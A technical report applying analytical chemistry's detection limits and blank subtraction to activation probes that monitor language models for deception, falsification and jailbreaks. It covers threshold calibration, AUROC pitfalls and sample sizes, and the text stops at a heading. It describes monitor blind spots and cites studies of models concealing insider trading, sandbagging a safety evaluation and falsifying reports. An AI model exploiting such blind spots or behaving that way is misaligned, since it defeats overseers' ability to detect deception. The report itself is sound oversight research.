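# Background subtraction and detection limits from analytical chemistry, applied to activation monitors for AI safety

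## What an activation monitor measures, and what chemists mean by background

An activation monitor is a small classifier attached to a large language model. As the model reads and writes text, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The monitor uses the activations from one layer to compute a score for some property, such as deception or help with a cyberattack, and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. Monitoring takes little extra compute because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Activations may also carry information that the model's written output leaves out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind that Google DeepMind already runs on its Gemini models, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026)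 describes an internal monitoring system that uses them as its first stage.

An activation monitor also gives innocent text a score, sometimes a high one. The score depends on the text's topic, length and style. Analytical chemists face a similar problem when they look for traces of a substance in blood, soil or food. Their instruments give a reading even when the substance is absent, and the reading varies with whatever else is in the sample. Over several decades, they have developed definitions and procedures for distinguishing a weak signal from this background.

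### From activations to an alarm

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to train a logistic regression classifier on the activations of one layer, using a labelled dataset. The result is called a linear probe. For an activation vector x, the probe computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each number in the vector and b is a constant. A second function converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to bring this value close to 1 for examples labelled positive and close to 0 for the rest, and leaves the language model unchanged.

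In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built one training set from contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another from simple role-playing scenarios. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses the role-playing data, with a second language model, GPT-4o, labelling each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive. A probe trained on such labels picks up whatever separates the honest examples from the deceptive ones. We hope this includes deception itself, but it could also be tone or topic if either differs between the two groups.

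A conversation has many tokens, but an alarm needs one number, so the monitor must combine the token scores. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compare four ways to do this: the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted average. Kramár and colleagues also use the highest mean over any short run of neighbouring tokens, and the highest value of a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight. A mean over the whole conversation can hide a short run of high scores. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token conversation score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is only 0.05, while the highest mean over ten neighbouring tokens is 5. But any method that takes a maximum gives a long innocent conversation more chances to produce a high score than a short one.

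The last step is to raise an alarm for any score at or above a threshold, which can produce false alarms and missed detections. Suppose a monitor gives ten benign conversations the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 8, and five deceptive ones 4.5, 6, 7, 7 and 9. With the threshold at 6, one of the ten benign conversations raises an alarm, a false positive rate of 10%, and four of the five deceptive ones do, a detection rate of 80%. Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 20%. Each pair of rates is called an operating point.

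Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The example has 50 pairs of one deceptive and one benign conversation. The deceptive one scores higher in 45 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold, so it is the same whether the threshold is 6 or 9.

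So a monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at a low false positive rate. In the benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reaches an AUROC of 0.979. It detects 56.8% of the falsifying trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task) at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

Those two false positive rates are measured per neutral turn, where a turn is a single step in an agent's work, while the detection rates are measured per trajectory. If 2% of benign turns raise an alarm and turns are independent, about 18% of ten-turn benign trajectories will contain at least one alarm. The source of the benign cases matters as much as the unit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold at a 1% false positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, and the rate on other benign text could be quite different. In *From Probe Scores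 to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 and an alarm budget of 10% raised alarms on 18.7% of safe attempts.

### The measurement equation

The chemical vocabulary comes from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which standardises the terms of the field. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities*, set out its recommendations on measurement and detection. They start from one equation:

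*y = B + A·x + e*

Here y is the signal from the instrument and x is the amount of the analyte, the substance the chemist is looking for. B is the blank, the signal when x is zero. A is the slope, the change in signal per unit of analyte, and e is random error with a mean of zero. Chemists call A the sensitivity, but as Currie notes, clinical chemists use that word for a detection rate, the share of affected patients who test positive, so "slope" is less ambiguous.

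The chemist calculates the amount by subtracting the estimated blank from the signal and dividing the result by the estimated slope. If the blank is 20 units and the slope is 5 units per microgram, a reading of 45 units means (45 − 20)/5 = 5 micrograms.

Either of the two estimates can be wrong. If the blank for this sample is really 30, a sample with no analyte reads 30, and the chemist reports 2 micrograms that aren't there. If other substances in the sample instead cut the slope to 2.5, five micrograms read 32.5, and the chemist reports half the true amount. With this lower slope, a sample with no analyte still reads 20, and the chemist correctly reports none. Chemists call everything in the sample except the analyte the matrix, and a change it causes in the signal for a given amount of analyte is a matrix effect.

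Currie distinguishes three null signals that B can represent. The instrumental background is the signal the instrument gives when no analyte or interfering substance is present. On some instruments, the operator can set it to zero. The baseline is that background plus the signals from other substances that fall in the same region as the analyte's signal. The blank, in the narrow sense, is contamination with the analyte itself from reagents, sampling or preparation.

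Chemists also use "blank" for the sample they run to measure the background. Eurachem's *Blanks in Method Validation* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. A procedural blank goes through every step of the analysis but contains no matrix, and is often just water. A sample blank has the real matrix without the analyte, such as human urine free of the drug being measured. Only the sample blank gives a realistic idea of the interference in real samples, but it can be hard to obtain.

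### The same terms for a monitor

No published study seems to apply IUPAC's procedures to activation monitors by name, so this report has to piece together the correspondence between the fields from two separate literatures. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, apply Currie's detection limits to language models that judge other models' work, and report finding no precedent in the evaluation of language models. They treat the judges as black boxes and don't examine activations. Outside language models, *Multimodal learning enables instant ionizing radiation alerts on unmodified mobile phones* (2025) uses Currie's formula with a neural network's expected false positives in place of background counts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, arrives at some of the same practices from within AI research.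 At one position in a model, directions already known to be related to morality scored lower on a test of moral content than random directions did, so a low score there could not show that moral content was absent.

| Chemistry | Activation monitor |
|---|---|
| Analyte | The behaviour the monitor is meant to detect |
| Sample | One turn, conversation or trajectory |
| Signal | The score |
| Blank | An input known to be benign, or its score |
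| Matrix | The surrounding text: its language, style, length and task |
| Interferent | Innocent content that raises the score |
| Slope | How far the score rises when the behaviour is present |
| Critical value | The threshold |

The three null signals carry over reasonably well to activation monitors. A probe's instrumental background is its score for text unrelated to the behaviour. This score depends on the constant b and on where ordinary activations lie along w. A developer can shift it to zero and move the threshold by the same amount without changing which texts trigger an alarm.

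Part of the baseline comes from harmless content that resembles harmful content, and this causes most of the difficulty. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful requests closely resemble common requests from people who defend computer systems.

A monitor's benign data can also be contaminated. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 conversations believed to be benign, but ten are deceptive and have the highest scores. If the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of the collection raises an alarm, those ten account for all the alarms. The threshold is then too high, and the monitor misses deceptive conversations with slightly lower scores.

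Tillman and Mossing study "prompted probing", in which a prompt describing the monitoring task goes into the model along with the text. The prompt is something like a reagent because it affects the activations too, so a proper blank for such a monitor has to include it.

A simple model shows why it is worth keeping blank and slope apart. Let benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let deception add 3 to the score. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% on benign conversations. Then keep that threshold and change one thing at a time:

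| Change | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Blank rises by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Blank falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Slope falls from 3 to 2 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |

If the blank rises by one standard deviation, 100,000 benign conversations produce about 9,200 false alarms instead of 1,000. The AUROC stays the same because benign and deceptive scores have risen together. A wider spread of benign scores also raises the false positive rate, which reaches 6% if the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation increases to 1.5.

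A loss of slope halves the detection rate but doesn't change the false alarm rate. A fall in the blank lowers detection by the same amount, but it also nearly eliminates false alarms, so a developer who tracks benign scores might notice it. The developer needs deceptive examples from the new kind of text to find a loss of slope, because it doesn't affect benign scores.

### Where the mapping is weak

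A chemist can prepare solutions with 1, 2 and 5 micrograms of lead, plot the signal against the amount, and read off the slope. Deception has no unit, so we can't do the same for a monitor. A deception dataset usually has only the labels "honest" and "deceptive", perhaps with "ambiguous" in between, so x, the amount of deception, is 0 or 1, and we can observe only the gap between the two groups of scores. If the gap shrinks in a new setting, the probe may respond less strongly there, or the deception may be milder. We can't tell which from the scores. For a monitor, "slope" is shorthand for that gap in a given kind of text.

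A higher score also probably does not mean more of anything. Zhu and Zhang gave their judges solutions with planted errors of known size. The readings separated wrong solutions from right ones at every size tested, but the gap between them depended on the type of error, not its size. Although this result concerns judges rather than probes, it is a reason not to read a probe's score as an amount.

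The second gap is the lack of a reference sample. Chemists check a method against certified reference materials, whose composition an authority has established by a more accurate method. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nothing comparable exists for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may be doing so by reflex, without aiming to mislead Alice. A model told to play a lying character may just be playing the part. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, in which case a false statement may be honest. Smith and colleagues think labels based on a model's written reasoning are sound for current models, but they doubt this will be enough in future.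 For now, a detection rate for deception measures how well a monitor agrees with somebody's labels. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more broadly that measurements of AI risk often fail to capture abstract concepts like deception accurately.

The analyte also doesn't seem to be a single substance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzed 2,000 probes. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved on it by 0.108. Chemists have a version of the measurement equation for several analytes at once, but it assumes they know which analytes there are.

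Benign text is much easier to collect. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on as few as one positive example alongside 1,750 negative ones, to imitate a developer who has seen a lot of good behaviour and hardly any bad. Such a developer can measure the blank well but can barely measure the slope, so chemistry's methods are more promising for the false positive rate.

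## Setting a threshold from blanks: Currie's limits and deception probes

A developer with plenty of benign conversations can choose a threshold from their scores alone, which fixes the monitor's false alarm rate on similar text. It doesn't determine how far deception must raise the score before the monitor reliably catches it. Chemists long used "detection limit" for both the threshold and this required increase. Lloyd Currie, who later wrote IUPAC's recommendations, distinguished the two in a short 1968 paper on measuring radioactivity.

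Currie worked at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a brief history that shares its title with his 1968 paper, describes how he applied eight published definitions of the detection limit to the same ten-minute count of a radioactive source, with a detector that registers 10% of the decays and a background of 20 counts per minute. The largest detection limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest.

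### When to declare a detection, and what a method can detect

In *The edge of reason* (2019), the Analytical Methods Committee of the Royal Society of Chemistry restates Currie's two questions. The first is how high a reading must be to differ significantly from the reading for a true blank. The second is how much analyte a sample must contain for its reading to exceed that level reliably. The chemist can observe only the reading and must infer the true amount from it.

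The answer to the question about readings is the critical value, *L*<sub>C</sub>. Suppose the chemist subtracts the blank from each reading, and that for samples with no analyte the result follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. The chemist accepts a false positive rate of 5%. In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so

*L*<sub>C</sub> = 1.645σ

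The answer to the question about true amounts is the detection limit, *L*<sub>D</sub>. Readings from a sample with a true signal of *L*<sub>D</sub> scatter around *L*<sub>D</sub>, and the chemist wants only 5% of them to fall below the critical value. If the scatter is still σ, then *L*<sub>D</sub> has to lie another 1.645σ above *L*<sub>C</sub>:

*L*<sub>D</sub> = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Dividing by the slope turns this signal into an amount of analyte.

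In Currie's radioactivity example, the background is 200 counts in ten minutes. Random counts have a standard deviation (σ) equal to the square root of their expected number, here about 14. If the chemist knows the average background precisely, the critical value is 23 counts above it, so a total of 224 or more is a detection. The detection limit is about 49 counts above background, which is 3.29σ plus a correction of 2.7 counts because the scatter of a count grows with its size. The detector registers one decay in ten, so the weakest source the method can reliably detect has about 49 decays per minute.

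An older convention used 3σ as both the critical value and the detection limit. Currie traces it to the spectrochemist H. Kaiser, who recommended three standard deviations of the blank as a measure of what a method could detect. Chemists then also used it to decide whether a particular sample contained the analyte. As a critical value, 3σ is strict, since only about one blank in 740 exceeds it. But readings from a sample with a true signal of 3σ scatter evenly around 3σ, so a laboratory that uses 3σ for both purposes will miss half of the samples that sit exactly at its detection limit. Catching 95% of samples with that critical value requires a true signal of about 4.6σ.

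A reading between *L*<sub>C</sub> and *L*<sub>D</sub> is therefore a detection, though many laboratories treat it as a negative. A reading below *L*<sub>C</sub> shows only that the true amount is probably below *L*<sub>D</sub>, so the analyte may still be present. Similarly, if a monitor detects some kind of deception 50% of the time, a conversation that raises no alarm is weak evidence of honesty.

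### What it costs to subtract a blank

The figures 1.645σ and 3.29σ assume that the chemist knows the average blank almost exactly, usually from many measurements. Often the chemist instead measures a single blank alongside each sample and subtracts it. That blank has a random error of its own. When two errors are independent their variances add, so the difference has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2σ, or 1.41σ. Both limits grow by the same factor:

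| How the chemist knows the blank | Critical value | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| Precisely, from many measurements | 1.645σ | 3.29σ |
| From one blank paired with each sample | 2.33σ | 4.65σ |

By coincidence, a threshold for a 1% false positive rate on a single score is also 2.33σ. In the radioactivity example, pairing raises the critical value from 23 counts to 33 and the detection limit from 49 to about 68. Averaging several blanks removes most of this increase. With ten blanks, the critical value is 1.73σ and the detection limit is 3.45σ.

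Chemists accept this drawback because a stored estimate of the blank can be wrong in a way that repetition won't reveal. Currie advises against reusing one estimate unless its uncertainty is very small, because the resulting systematic error can be as large as the detection limit.

When a monitor's fixed threshold is set on thousands of benign conversations, uncertainty in the blank adds almost no noise. Suppose the developer instead scored a matched benign text beside every conversation and subtracted that score. If the two scores have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. So subtraction makes the scores less noisy only when topic, length and style account for more than half of the variance and the matched text shares them. The standard deviation falls to 0.63σ at a correlation of 0.8 but rises to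 1.26σ at 0.2.

### A deception probe with ordinary chat as its blank

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the version that learns from contrasting instructions. A system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and is followed by a statement of fact with its last five words removed. The probe learns from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. Since the statements are short and plain, the two classes differ mainly in the instruction.

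The test scenarios were much less like a list of facts. In one, the model traded shares on inside information and concealed it. In another, it deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test datasets. They set the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on unrelated chat, and at that threshold the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

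In Currie's terms, this threshold is a critical value, and its blank is everyday chat. The AUROCs used a different blank, honest responses to the test scenarios. An honest answer about a suspicious share trade may well score higher than a recipe. Suppose chat scores average 0, honest answers in the scenario average 1.5 and deceptive ones average 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.96. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate on chat and catches 95% of the deceptive answers, but it also flags 20% of the honest answers in the scenario. These numbers are invented, but they fit the lower end of both reported ranges. Measuring false positives only on chat would not have revealed the 20% rate.

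Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this size in *Beyond AUROC*. They trained a linear probe to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate on curated instructions. But the probe for Llama 2 flagged 19.8% of benign prompts from real chatbot users.

A second problem with the 95% figure is that Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published performance only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages across the chat responses. The code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the chat responses. When the threshold was set from the response averages, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

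Detection can fall only if the threshold rises, so more than 1% of chat responses must have exceeded the original threshold. This is a little surprising, since single tokens usually vary more than averages do, but response length could explain it. For example, a pool might contain 95 long responses of 200 tokens each, with token scores between −1 and 1 that average 0, and five short responses of five tokens each, with every token scoring 3. The short responses supply 0.13% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool is at most 1. All five short responses exceed it, for a false positive rate of 5% per response. Whatever the cause was here, the chat responses failed as a procedural blank because their token scores were not averaged, which was one step of the procedure.

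### From an AUROC to a detection rate

Currie's reasoning can also be used to check whether an AUROC is high enough. If benign and deceptive scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a 1% false positive rate puts the threshold 2.33σ above the benign mean. To catch 95% of deceptive cases, the deceptive mean must be another 1.645σ above the threshold, so the two means must be 3.97σ apart.

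The AUROC depends on the difference between a random deceptive score and a random benign one. This difference has a mean equal to the gap and a standard deviation of √2σ, by the same addition of variances that makes a paired blank expensive. If *d* is the gap in units of σ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

and the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is Φ(*d* − 2.33). A gap of 3.97σ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.9975.

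| AUROC | Gap between means | Detection at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 2.48σ | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.979 | 2.88σ | 71% | 79% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 3.29σ | 83% | 89% | 95% |
| 0.9975 | 3.97σ | 95% | 97% | 99% |

Currie's standard detection limit, which allows a 5% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. Many published probes fall short of that, and a developer who wants a 1% false positive rate needs a higher AUROC still.

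The table is optimistic for at least one real probe, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, which has an AUROC of 0.979. An agent falsifies when it tells its user something the record of its work contradicts. The probe reads the activations of a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processes transcripts of Gemini agents. Each trajectory's score is its highest token score. A language model labels the trajectories by comparing the agent's reports with what its tools returned. There were 37 falsifying trajectories and 295 others.

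The probe caught 7 of the 37 (19%) at a false positive rate of 1%, 21 (57%) at 2%, and all of them at 5%. The bell curves predict about 26, 29 and 33 at those rates. Chance can't explain the shortfall from 26 (70%) to 7, since a 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 37 runs from roughly 9% to 34%.

One possible explanation is that the AUROC and the thresholds use different negatives, as they did for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *AgentDecept* sets its thresholds on turns, lists its negatives as trajectories, and doesn't specify which of them enter the AUROC. But we can check the AUROC against the three reported points. It is the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate and never goes down. If the curve passes through those points, the area must be between 0.969 and 0.988. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.978, almost exactly the reported value.

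Suppose the AUROC used whole trajectories as negatives. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, rates of 1%, 2% and 5% per turn would become 15%, 28% and 56% per trajectory, and the AUROC could be at most about 0.82. So either the AUROC uses turns, or the false alarms are concentrated in a few trajectories. Either way, the reported figures are compatible with a single set of negatives, and the likely explanation is the shape of the score distributions.

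The three detection rates roughly show that shape. Every falsifying trajectory scored above the 95th percentile of neutral turns, but 30 of the 37 didn't reach the 99th. Bell curves of different widths can reproduce this. If the falsifying scores have about a quarter of the spread of the neutral ones, and a mean 2.1 neutral standard deviations above the neutral mean, the AUROC is 0.979 and the detection rates are 19%, 57% and 96%. Taking the maximum over many tokens might produce such narrow scores, because a maximum tends to vary less than a single value. A long upper tail among the neutral turns would produce the same rates. We can't tell which it is from the rates alone, because stretching the top of the scale changes the shape of both distributions without reordering the scores.

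### What a long tail does to the formulas

Currie defines the critical value as the level that blanks exceed at the accepted false-positive rate, and the detection limit as the true signal whose measurements fall below that level at the accepted miss rate. These definitions apply to any distribution, but the multiples 1.645 and 3.29 are valid only for normal distributions with a known, constant standard deviation.

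In the extreme case of a counting experiment with no background, any count is a detection, and the chemist misses a source only when it produces no counts. Currie's formula based on a normal distribution puts the detection limit at 2.71 expected counts. His exact calculation, which NIST cites, gives 3.00, because a source with three expected counts produces none 5% of the time.

A long tail in the benign scores does more damage to a monitor. If benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deceptive scores have mean 3.97 and the same standard deviation, the monitor detects 95% of deceptive conversations at a 1% false positive rate. Now suppose 2% of the benign conversations are replaced with ones that the probe scores like deception, such as fiction about liars, and that their scores average 4. A developer who applies the 2.33σ rule to the mean and standard deviation of all the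 benign scores sets the threshold at 2.75 and gets a false positive rate of 2.1% instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to 4.0 brings the rate back to 1%, but the monitor then catches only 49% of the deceptive conversations. The AUROC falls only slightly, from 0.9975 to 0.987.

The AUROC barely changes because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it. A monitor that detected nothing at false positive rates below 1% could still have an AUROC of 0.99. Tehabsim and colleagues found jailbreak detectors with high AUROCs that detected few attacks of some types at a low false positive rate. They recommend treating the AUROC as a secondary measure.

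When blank measurements aren't normally distributed, chemists and biologists set the threshold by rank. *Tracking Chlamydia and Syphilis in the Detroit Metro Area by Molecular Analysis* describes tests for bacterial DNA in environmental samples, with pure water and sterilised wastewater as blanks. The blank results, collected over two days, weren't normally distributed, so the researchers ranked 96 of them from lowest to highest and took the 92nd as the critical value.

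The detection limit can also be estimated without assuming that readings follow a normal distribution. *Sensitive and quantitative detection of cardiac troponin I* describes a blood test for a heart protein and reports readings from samples with small known amounts of it. The researchers used three samples whose readings exceeded the limit for blanks more than 95% of the time, and took the median of their 60 combined readings as the detection limit.

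Setting a probe's threshold at the 99th percentile of benign scores is the same ranking method, so it works even when the scores have a long tail, provided the benign sample is large enough to contain the tail. However, a long tail does invalidate any detection rate calculated from an AUROC, so the detection rate has to be measured on real positive cases at the actual threshold.

### A detection limit without a dose

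The troponin researchers could add a known amount of protein to a sample and increase it until the test responded. Deception probes have no equivalent series of known amounts to test against. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) sort their training lies by type into fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and they use a single label even for exaggeration, which comes in degrees. They report AUROCs, and detection rates at a default threshold of 0.5 on the probe's output, so readers can't calculate a detection limit for any of the three types.

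A developer can still state a detection limit in units of the monitor's score. For a 1% false positive rate and 95% detection, if the blank and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, their means must be 3.97σ apart. The developer can compare that with the gap for a given kind of deception in a given kind of text. This is useful for planning, but the limit doesn't correspond to a lie of any particular size.

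The length of the deceptive passage is closer to a true dose. Suppose a monitor averages its scores over a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the averages for benign conversations have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each deceptive token adds 5 to its own score. The average must rise by 0.397, which takes about 80 deceptive tokens. One could test this by inserting deceptive passages of different lengths into honest conversations, much as a chemist adds a known amount of analyte to a real sample. This would give a detection limit for the amount of deceptive text. It would not measure how serious the deception is, and one short false sentence can be very serious.

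For most purposes, developers can instead report the monitor's detection rate for each kind of behaviour at a stated threshold, and its false positive rate on benign text similar to that in deployment. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend this for jailbreaks, with a separate detection rate for each family of attack. A developer could then call a kind of behaviour detectable if the monitor catches at least 95% of cases, which keeps Currie's 5% limit on misses without requiring a measure of dose.

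Supporting such a claim requires more positive cases than most studies have. *AgentDecept* reports catching all 37 of its falsifying trajectories at the 5% threshold, but a monitor with a true detection rate of 92% would also catch all 37 about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95% would require catching 59 out of 59.

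## How many benign samples a threshold needs: the EPA procedure and four agent benchmarks

The reliability of a threshold at the 99th percentile of benign scores depends on the sample used to set it. Seven benign conversations are too few to give a meaningful 99th percentile. Laboratories that test wastewater often work with samples this small, because each extra measurement takes time and materials. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides a standard procedure for them in *Definition and Procedure for the Determination of the Method Detection Limit* (2016), which specifies how many blanks a laboratory needs, how to calculate a limit from them, and when to recalculate it.

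The EPA's method detection limit (MDL) is the lowest measured concentration that a laboratory can report with 99% confidence that it differs from a blank. *The New EPA MDL Procedure*, a set of training slides from the NELAC Institute, which drafted the current version of the procedure, points out that this is a critical value in Currie's terms, despite its name. For a monitor, the equivalent is a threshold with a 1% false positive rate.

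### Seven spikes and seven blanks

The procedure uses blanks and "spikes", which are samples of clean water with a small known amount of the analyte added. A laboratory that is starting to use a method goes through five steps:

1. It makes a rough estimate of the limit, for example the mean of some blanks plus three standard deviations, and prepares spikes at about two to ten times that concentration.
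2. It takes at least seven spikes and seven blanks through every step of the method. It prepares them in at least three batches on three dates, and analyses them on three dates. It may leave out a result after a documented failure, such as a cracked vial, but not because a statistical test calls the result an outlier.
3. It calculates a limit from the spikes, which is their standard deviation multiplied by *t*. For seven samples, *t* is 3.143.
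4. It calculates a limit from the blanks, which is their mean plus *t* times their standard deviation. If the mean is negative, it uses zero instead.
5. It adopts the higher of the two limits.

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. If the laboratory knew the standard deviation exactly, the multiplier for a 1% false positive rate would be 2.33. A standard deviation estimated from seven results may well be too small, so *t* is larger. With 100 results, *t* falls to 2.365.

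Some instruments give no number for a clean blank. If only some of the blanks give a number, the limit from the blanks is the highest result. A laboratory with at least 100 blanks can use their 99th percentile instead. In EPA's example, a laboratory has 164 blanks, and the three highest results are 1.9, 5.0 and 10. Since 0.99 × 164 is 162.36, which rounds to 162, the limit is the 162nd result from the lowest, which is 1.9.

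After that, the laboratory runs two spikes per instrument each quarter it uses the method, and keeps the results of its routine blanks. At least once every 13 months, it recalculates both limits from up to two years of data. It may keep the old limit if the new one is between half and twice the old one and fewer than 3% of the blanks exceed the old one.

### Why Revision 2 added blanks

The version from the 1980s used only spikes. Multiplying their standard deviation by *t* shows how far above zero a reading must be before noise is an unlikely explanation, but this works only if blanks average zero. Hanley (2018) objects in *Overview of the Method Detection Limit (MDL) Revision 2* that laboratories can't easily measure zero and that even well-run ones find some analyte in their blanks. This matters more now that detectors are better. According to EPA's question-and-answer page *Method Detection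 Limit*, contamination can now affect the limit more than the instrument does. Many laboratories also ran their spikes just after servicing the instrument, which gave them a best-case limit.

Phosphorus measurements from August and September 2017, which the NELAC Institute uses as an exercise, show how much blanks can affect the detection limit. Seven spikes had a standard deviation of 0.002, which gives a limit of 0.007. Seven blanks had a standard deviation of 0.010, which gives a limit of 0.031, more than four times as high. None of those seven blanks exceeded 0.007, so checking the spike-based limit against them would not have revealed a problem. The laboratory also had a set of 149 blanks, whose 99th percentile was 0.020, nearly three times the limit from the spikes but a third lower than the limit from seven blanks. In this case, having more blanks would let the laboratory report smaller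 amounts of phosphorus.

A default threshold of 0.5 on a probe's output has the same weakness as the old procedure, because it assumes where the benign scores lie.

### What seven blanks can establish

If a laboratory sets its limit at the highest of seven blanks, a new blank from the same process has a 1/8 probability, or 12.5%, of exceeding it, because each of the eight blanks is equally likely to be the highest. For *n* blanks, the probability is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution.

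That is far from 99% confidence. The limit from the spikes may be higher, which would reduce the rate, but the highest blank alone doesn't give a 1% rate until the laboratory has 99 blanks. With 100 blanks, the rate can rise to about 2%, because the laboratory can then use the 99th percentile, which is the second highest result, and a new blank exceeds that with probability 2/101.

The *t* formula does better if the blanks follow a bell curve. A new blank then exceeds the limit 1.3% of the time on average, rather than 1%, because the formula ignores the uncertainty in the mean. But about 7% of laboratories would get a limit that more than 5% of their future blanks exceed, because their seven results happened to lie low or close together. Currie estimates that it takes about 50 observations to know a standard deviation to within 10%. With seven, the uncertainty is about 29%.

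Currie adds that the shape of a distribution is even harder to determine than its standard deviation. If 2% of benign conversations are fiction that scores like deception, a sample of seven will contain none of them 87% of the time, and a sample of 100 will contain none 13% of the time. A developer whose sample contained none would have no reason to suspect a long tail.

The 3% test for keeping an old limit is also fairly weak. With 50 blanks, "fewer than 3%" means at most one may exceed the limit. If the true exceedance rate has risen to 5%, the old limit still passes 28% of the time. With the minimum of seven blanks, none may exceed the limit, and a limit with a true exceedance rate of 10% passes 48% of the time. The test will detect a badly contaminated laboratory, but it can't reliably distinguish a 1% rate from a 5% rate.

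### From an average rate to a guarantee

The probability of 1/8 is an average over many laboratories, each with its own seven blanks. A developer with one monitor is interested in a single threshold, and can require 95% confidence that the threshold's true false positive rate is at most some target α.

Imagine the score that exactly a share α of all benign cases exceed. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest of *m* benign scores, the true rate is above α only if all *m* scores fell below that point. Each one does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the probability of this bad luck is (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>. It has to be 5% or less, which means

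*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

This gives 29 benign cases for a 10% rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. For low rates, the requirement is close to 3/α, so certifying a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. (The figure of 59 deceptive cases for a 95% detection rate comes from the same formula.)

| Benign cases | Average false positive rate, threshold at the highest score | Lowest rate the developer can certify with 95% confidence |
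|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5% | 35% |
| 23 | 4.2% | 12% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

The same minimum applies in other fields that use automatic alarms. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates that 150 normal items from a production line give only 77.85% confidence in a 1% rate. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), which concerns a monitor for surgical video, uses 90% confidence, which requires only 22 cases for a 10% rate and 230 for 1%. Experts disagreed on just 20 of its development cases, too few to certify even a 10% rate for that group.

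Guaranteeing a false alarm rate from a small sample requires a higher threshold, which misses some deception that a lower one would catch. With 59 benign cases, a developer willing to accept 5% false alarms has to set the threshold at the highest score, which gives an average rate of 1.7%. With 372 cases, the 12th highest score is enough to guarantee a rate of at most 5%, and the average rate is 3.2%.

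Some developers set the threshold at the highest benign score without working out the false-positive rate it implies, so the rate depends on how many samples they happened to use. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines this practice in software that detects intruders from records of computer activity. For one model, using only part of the benign validation data raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, even though the model and its test scores were unchanged.

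### What counts as one case

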